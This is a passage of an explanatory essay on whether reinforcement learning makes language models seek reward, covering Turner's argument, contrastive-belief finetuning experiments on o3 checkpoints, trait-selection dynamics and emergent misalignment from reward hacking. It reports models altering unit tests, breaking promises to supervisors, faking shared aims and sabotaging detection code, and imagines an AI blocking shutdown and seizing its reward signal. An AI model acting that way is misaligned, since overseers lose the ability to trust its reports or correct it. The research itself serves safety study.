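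Critics reply that even these methods can produce an agent that tracks its reward. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it if the rewards swap after training. Now suppose the network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and trains in a world where the rewards sometimes swap. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, then changes to the other one without any change to its weights. A training algorithm that doesn't plan has thus produced a network that learns from rewards by itself.

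This network uses rewards as information about the levers. That doesn't show whether it would prefer a faked reward to a real one, because its training never distinguished between them.

Olli Järviniemi praised Turner's essay in a review and later added that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely and don't contradict the essay's main point. His example was a Claude model that cheated on *unit tests* (small automatic checks of a program).

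Turner has since moved closer to the critics' view. Turner originally assumed that an agent would form other goals before it knew anything about reward. But a language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, including from stories in which intelligent machines pursue it, so training can strengthen such ideas from the start. Partly for this reason, Turner considered reward optimisers more likely by December 2025 than in 2022, but still held that reward is not by definition an agent's goal.

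Turner also argues that the cheating seen in language models is mostly different from pursuing reward. A model that hard-codes the expected answers to a test has found an unintended way to pass, but this doesn't show that it pursues the reward signal. Even when a model writes about wanting a higher reward, the words may refer only to doing well. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that tampers with its reward signal and reliably prefers reward to completing its task.

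### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

Researchers can test whether a model acts on its beliefs about reward by changing those beliefs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's outputs.

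Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model can cheat out of habit, for example by always telling the test software to skip difficult tests, without thinking about a grader. A reward-seeking model may never cheat if it believes that honest work scores best.

The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. They used *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on invented documents until it treats their claims as facts. The method has four steps:

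1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one kind of output and another authority prefers the opposite.
2. A language model turns each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and internal memos.
3. One copy of the model under study trains on these documents, and a second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped.
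4. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each does what the grader supposedly wants.

The documents describe only what each authority prefers, never how AI models behave, because the model could simply imitate such descriptions.

Most of the experiments used harmless choices of programming style. These were whether to build a Python list with a loop or with a compact expression called a *comprehension*, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program stop. The authorities opposed to the grader were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law.

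The opposing authority is essential. In early experiments without one, models inferred that if one authority wanted comprehensions, others probably did too. A model might then write comprehensions to please its users, even though the documents mentioned only the grader. With opposing preferences, the measure is

gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops) − (share when the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions)

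A positive gap means the model favours the grader. To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and further training had moved it towards users, though not far enough.

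### Reward-seeking over one training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these weren't the models OpenAI released. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies to cover every pair of authorities, each style choice and both directions, then tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

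On average, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more, whichever authority opposed it. Their preference changed comparatively little when two other authorities conflicted, such as users and EU law, so the increase was specific to the grader. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task involving a broken promise, but smaller and less consistent on realistic programming exercises and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma.

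In the broken-promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can finish its work only by using that tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
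|---|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Believing that the grader wanted finished tasks didn't make the late checkpoint more dishonest, since it had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents. Believing that the grader wanted honesty changed its behavior much more. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also made honesty more prominent in general, because both copies of the early checkpoint broke fewer promises than before. Results were similar in a second task, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies official reports.

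In one example the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, promised not to use the tool, and used it.

Training a model to cheat also made it more reward-seeking. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks with unit tests until it learned to alter the test files. On short Python tasks that compared for loops with comprehensions, this model's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a similar experiment with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had already judged that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the cheating more deeply than Kimi K2.5 did. The documents never mentioned altering test files, so the increase probably reflects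 something broader than that one trick.

### What the gap shows about motives

A large gap shows that a belief about the grader changed what the model did, but not why the model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it so that training leaves some other goal unchanged, and the definition is meant to cover both. It might also write whatever the tests check for out of learned habit. None of the tasks offered reward without completion in the way Turner's definition requires, so the results don't settle whether these checkpoints were reward optimisers.

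The measure is also relative, so a model that sides with the grader against users may follow something else more strongly, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, which the experiments didn't include. Differences in how convincing the documents are could favour one authority and so affect the size of a gap. But as Højmark and colleagues point out, they can't explain why the gap grew between checkpoints given the same documents. Højmark and colleagues also found that neither better learning of the documents nor longer reasoning in later checkpoints explained the trend.

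All the checkpoints came from one training run, so the effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the online author vigji (2026) repeated the comparison on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warn that a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model could be due to the documents. Differences in the models' training could also explain the different results.

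Other evidence suggests that o3 isn't an isolated case. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. A model can be aware of a grader without trying to satisfy it, but in Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

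If a model seeks reward, a good score on a safety test is harder to interpret, because the model may behave well only when it expects to be graded. More training on the same kind of test might teach it what the grader rewards without changing its motive.

### Which traits training selects

Since reward-seeking and honest effort can earn the same reward, other features of training must determine which one spreads. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, explores this with a mathematical model that sorts a system's attempts into those that involve reasoning about the grader and those that don't. In the model, both kinds can improve with practice and eventually reach a perfect score.

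A simplified example shows how selection works. Suppose a system reasons about the grader in 1% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 40% of the time. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their success, the odds that an attempt includes such reasoning grow by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 per round. After 11 or 12 rounds, about half of all attempts include it. But if the other attempts also reach a 60% success rate after five rounds, the share that includes it stays at about 7%.

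In a single environment, reward-seeking can therefore win either by succeeding more often from the start or by improving quickly enough to overtake the ordinary approach. How common it is at first also matters, because training can strengthen only what the system tries. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls the result "rich-get-richer" dynamics. With the same advantage in success, a trait's share initially grows about 25 times as fast if it starts at 50% as it does if it starts at 1%, because the growth is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the trait's share.

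Suppose the system trains in many environments, and an improvement in one partly carries over to the others. Skill at working out what a grader rewards might carry over at a rate of 10%, and skill at one particular puzzle at 1%. With 100 environments, the grader skill improves 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as fast as in a single environment, and the puzzle skill only 1 + 99 × 0.01 ≈ 2 times as fast. More varied training then favours reward-seeking, even if the system rarely reasons about graders at first. In the essay's model, each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reasoning about graders multiplies the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor.

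The conclusion depends on reward-seeking having an advantage that carries over well between tasks. The essay assumes that practice at ordinary methods doesn't help reward-seeking attempts at all, and that every attempt is clearly one or the other. Readers pointed out that reasoning about a grader takes effort, which the model leaves out, and that specialised motives might make the best strategies easier to find. They also noted that many harmless skills, such as arithmetic, carry over between tasks. The essay proposes testing the theory on language models in which researchers can measure or set these quantities.

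Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework called *Trait Selection Decomposition*. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and the researchers checked it on several training set-ups. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

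If a developer spreads 10,000 attempts evenly over 10 environments, for example, a trick that works in only one of them gets up to 1,000 attempts' worth of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets at most 10. A strategy that works in every environment can benefit from all 10,000 attempts either way.

This complicates the remedy for the coin-collecting agent. Moving the coin helps the agent learn the intended goal because running to the right becomes a bad strategy. But varying the environment may not separate doing well from pleasing the grader, since every training environment has a grader and a model that correctly predicts its judgement loses no reward. To separate the two, a developer would need situations in which pleasing the grader scores badly, which is impossible if the grader's judgement is the score.

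### What models learn from cheating

If reward strengthens the computations behind an action, rewarding a model for cheating might strengthen more than the particular trick it used. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, through synthetic documents or instructions, then trained it in some of Anthropic's real programming environments where those tricks worked. One trick was to end a program early with an exit code that the test software treats as success.

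The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to passing unit tests, where it pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

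The study found three effective mitigations:

- preventing the model from cheating in the first place
- using more varied situations in safety training, so that they resemble agents' work as well as conversations
- *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting

With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated almost every time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The reward and the rewarded actions were much the same, but the prompt changed what cheating meant, from defying the developers to doing something they allowed. This is good evidence for Turner's view that a reward's effect depends on the computations it strengthens, so a designer can't infer a model's motives from the reward function alone.

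Inoculation is an incomplete solution because a model given permission to cheat still cheats. Højmark and colleagues also cite later work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues in which common remedies of this kind hid misbehaviour until particular cues triggered it, instead of removing it.

Preventing cheating is difficult too, because penalising the cheating that a monitor detects also rewards any form of cheating that it misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, let the model learn from the cheating that a monitor catches, but confine this learning to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In their experiments, this could also prevent kinds of cheating that the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors, so it isn't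 clear whether the method would confine the more elaborate cheating of larger models.

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to strengthen beneficial traits. Their models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in areas the training didn't cover, and the improvement persisted when people tried to undermine it. A reward-seeker could also do well on such tests, so it would be useful to measure how these models' behaviour changes when their beliefs about their grader change.

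### The case for studying reward functions

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies how future AI might resemble the human brain, argues that designing reward functions should be a research field of its own. Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to come from agents that plan and keep learning from experience, not from language models like today's. Researchers have put great effort into the learning algorithms for such agents but little into finding rewards that would give them good motives. Existing reward functions mostly suit games and similar tasks, and Byrnes thinks they would make a very capable planner ruthless.

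People provide some reason for hope. According to Byrnes, the human brain also has a built-in reward function, which includes social rewards such as those behind compassion and the desire for approval. Most people grow up caring about someone besides themselves. Researchers in a field of reward function design would try to explain which rewards produce which motives, and then find rewards that produce kind motives in machines.

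One objection is that no fixed formula that reduces a goal to a single number stays reliable under strong optimisation. Any formula leaves something out, and a better optimiser is more likely to find actions that score highly because of the omission. The language model that learned to write nonsense when its drift penalty was too weak is a small-scale example.

A comment on *Physics of RL* describes a designer who tries to make someone healthier by rewarding an AI for improvements in the person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The AI could suggest exercise and offer encouragement, as the designer intended. A more powerful AI might score higher by forcing the person to exercise forever and preventing anyone from switching the AI off. It might also seize control of the reward signal and set it to the maximum. A better formula for health could make forced exercise less rewarding, but it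 wouldn't stop an agent that cares only about the signal from seizing control of it.

The objection applies most clearly to an agent that searches for the highest possible reward. If Turner is right, many trained agents won't do that, and an imperfect reward function could still teach them good habits. Byrnes's planners are closer to the agents that Turner's essay excludes, so their designers can't count on the same result. The human example is inconclusive, because people can override some built-in rewards but also become addicted to drugs, and nobody has had the power to pursue a reward as far as a much more capable planner could.
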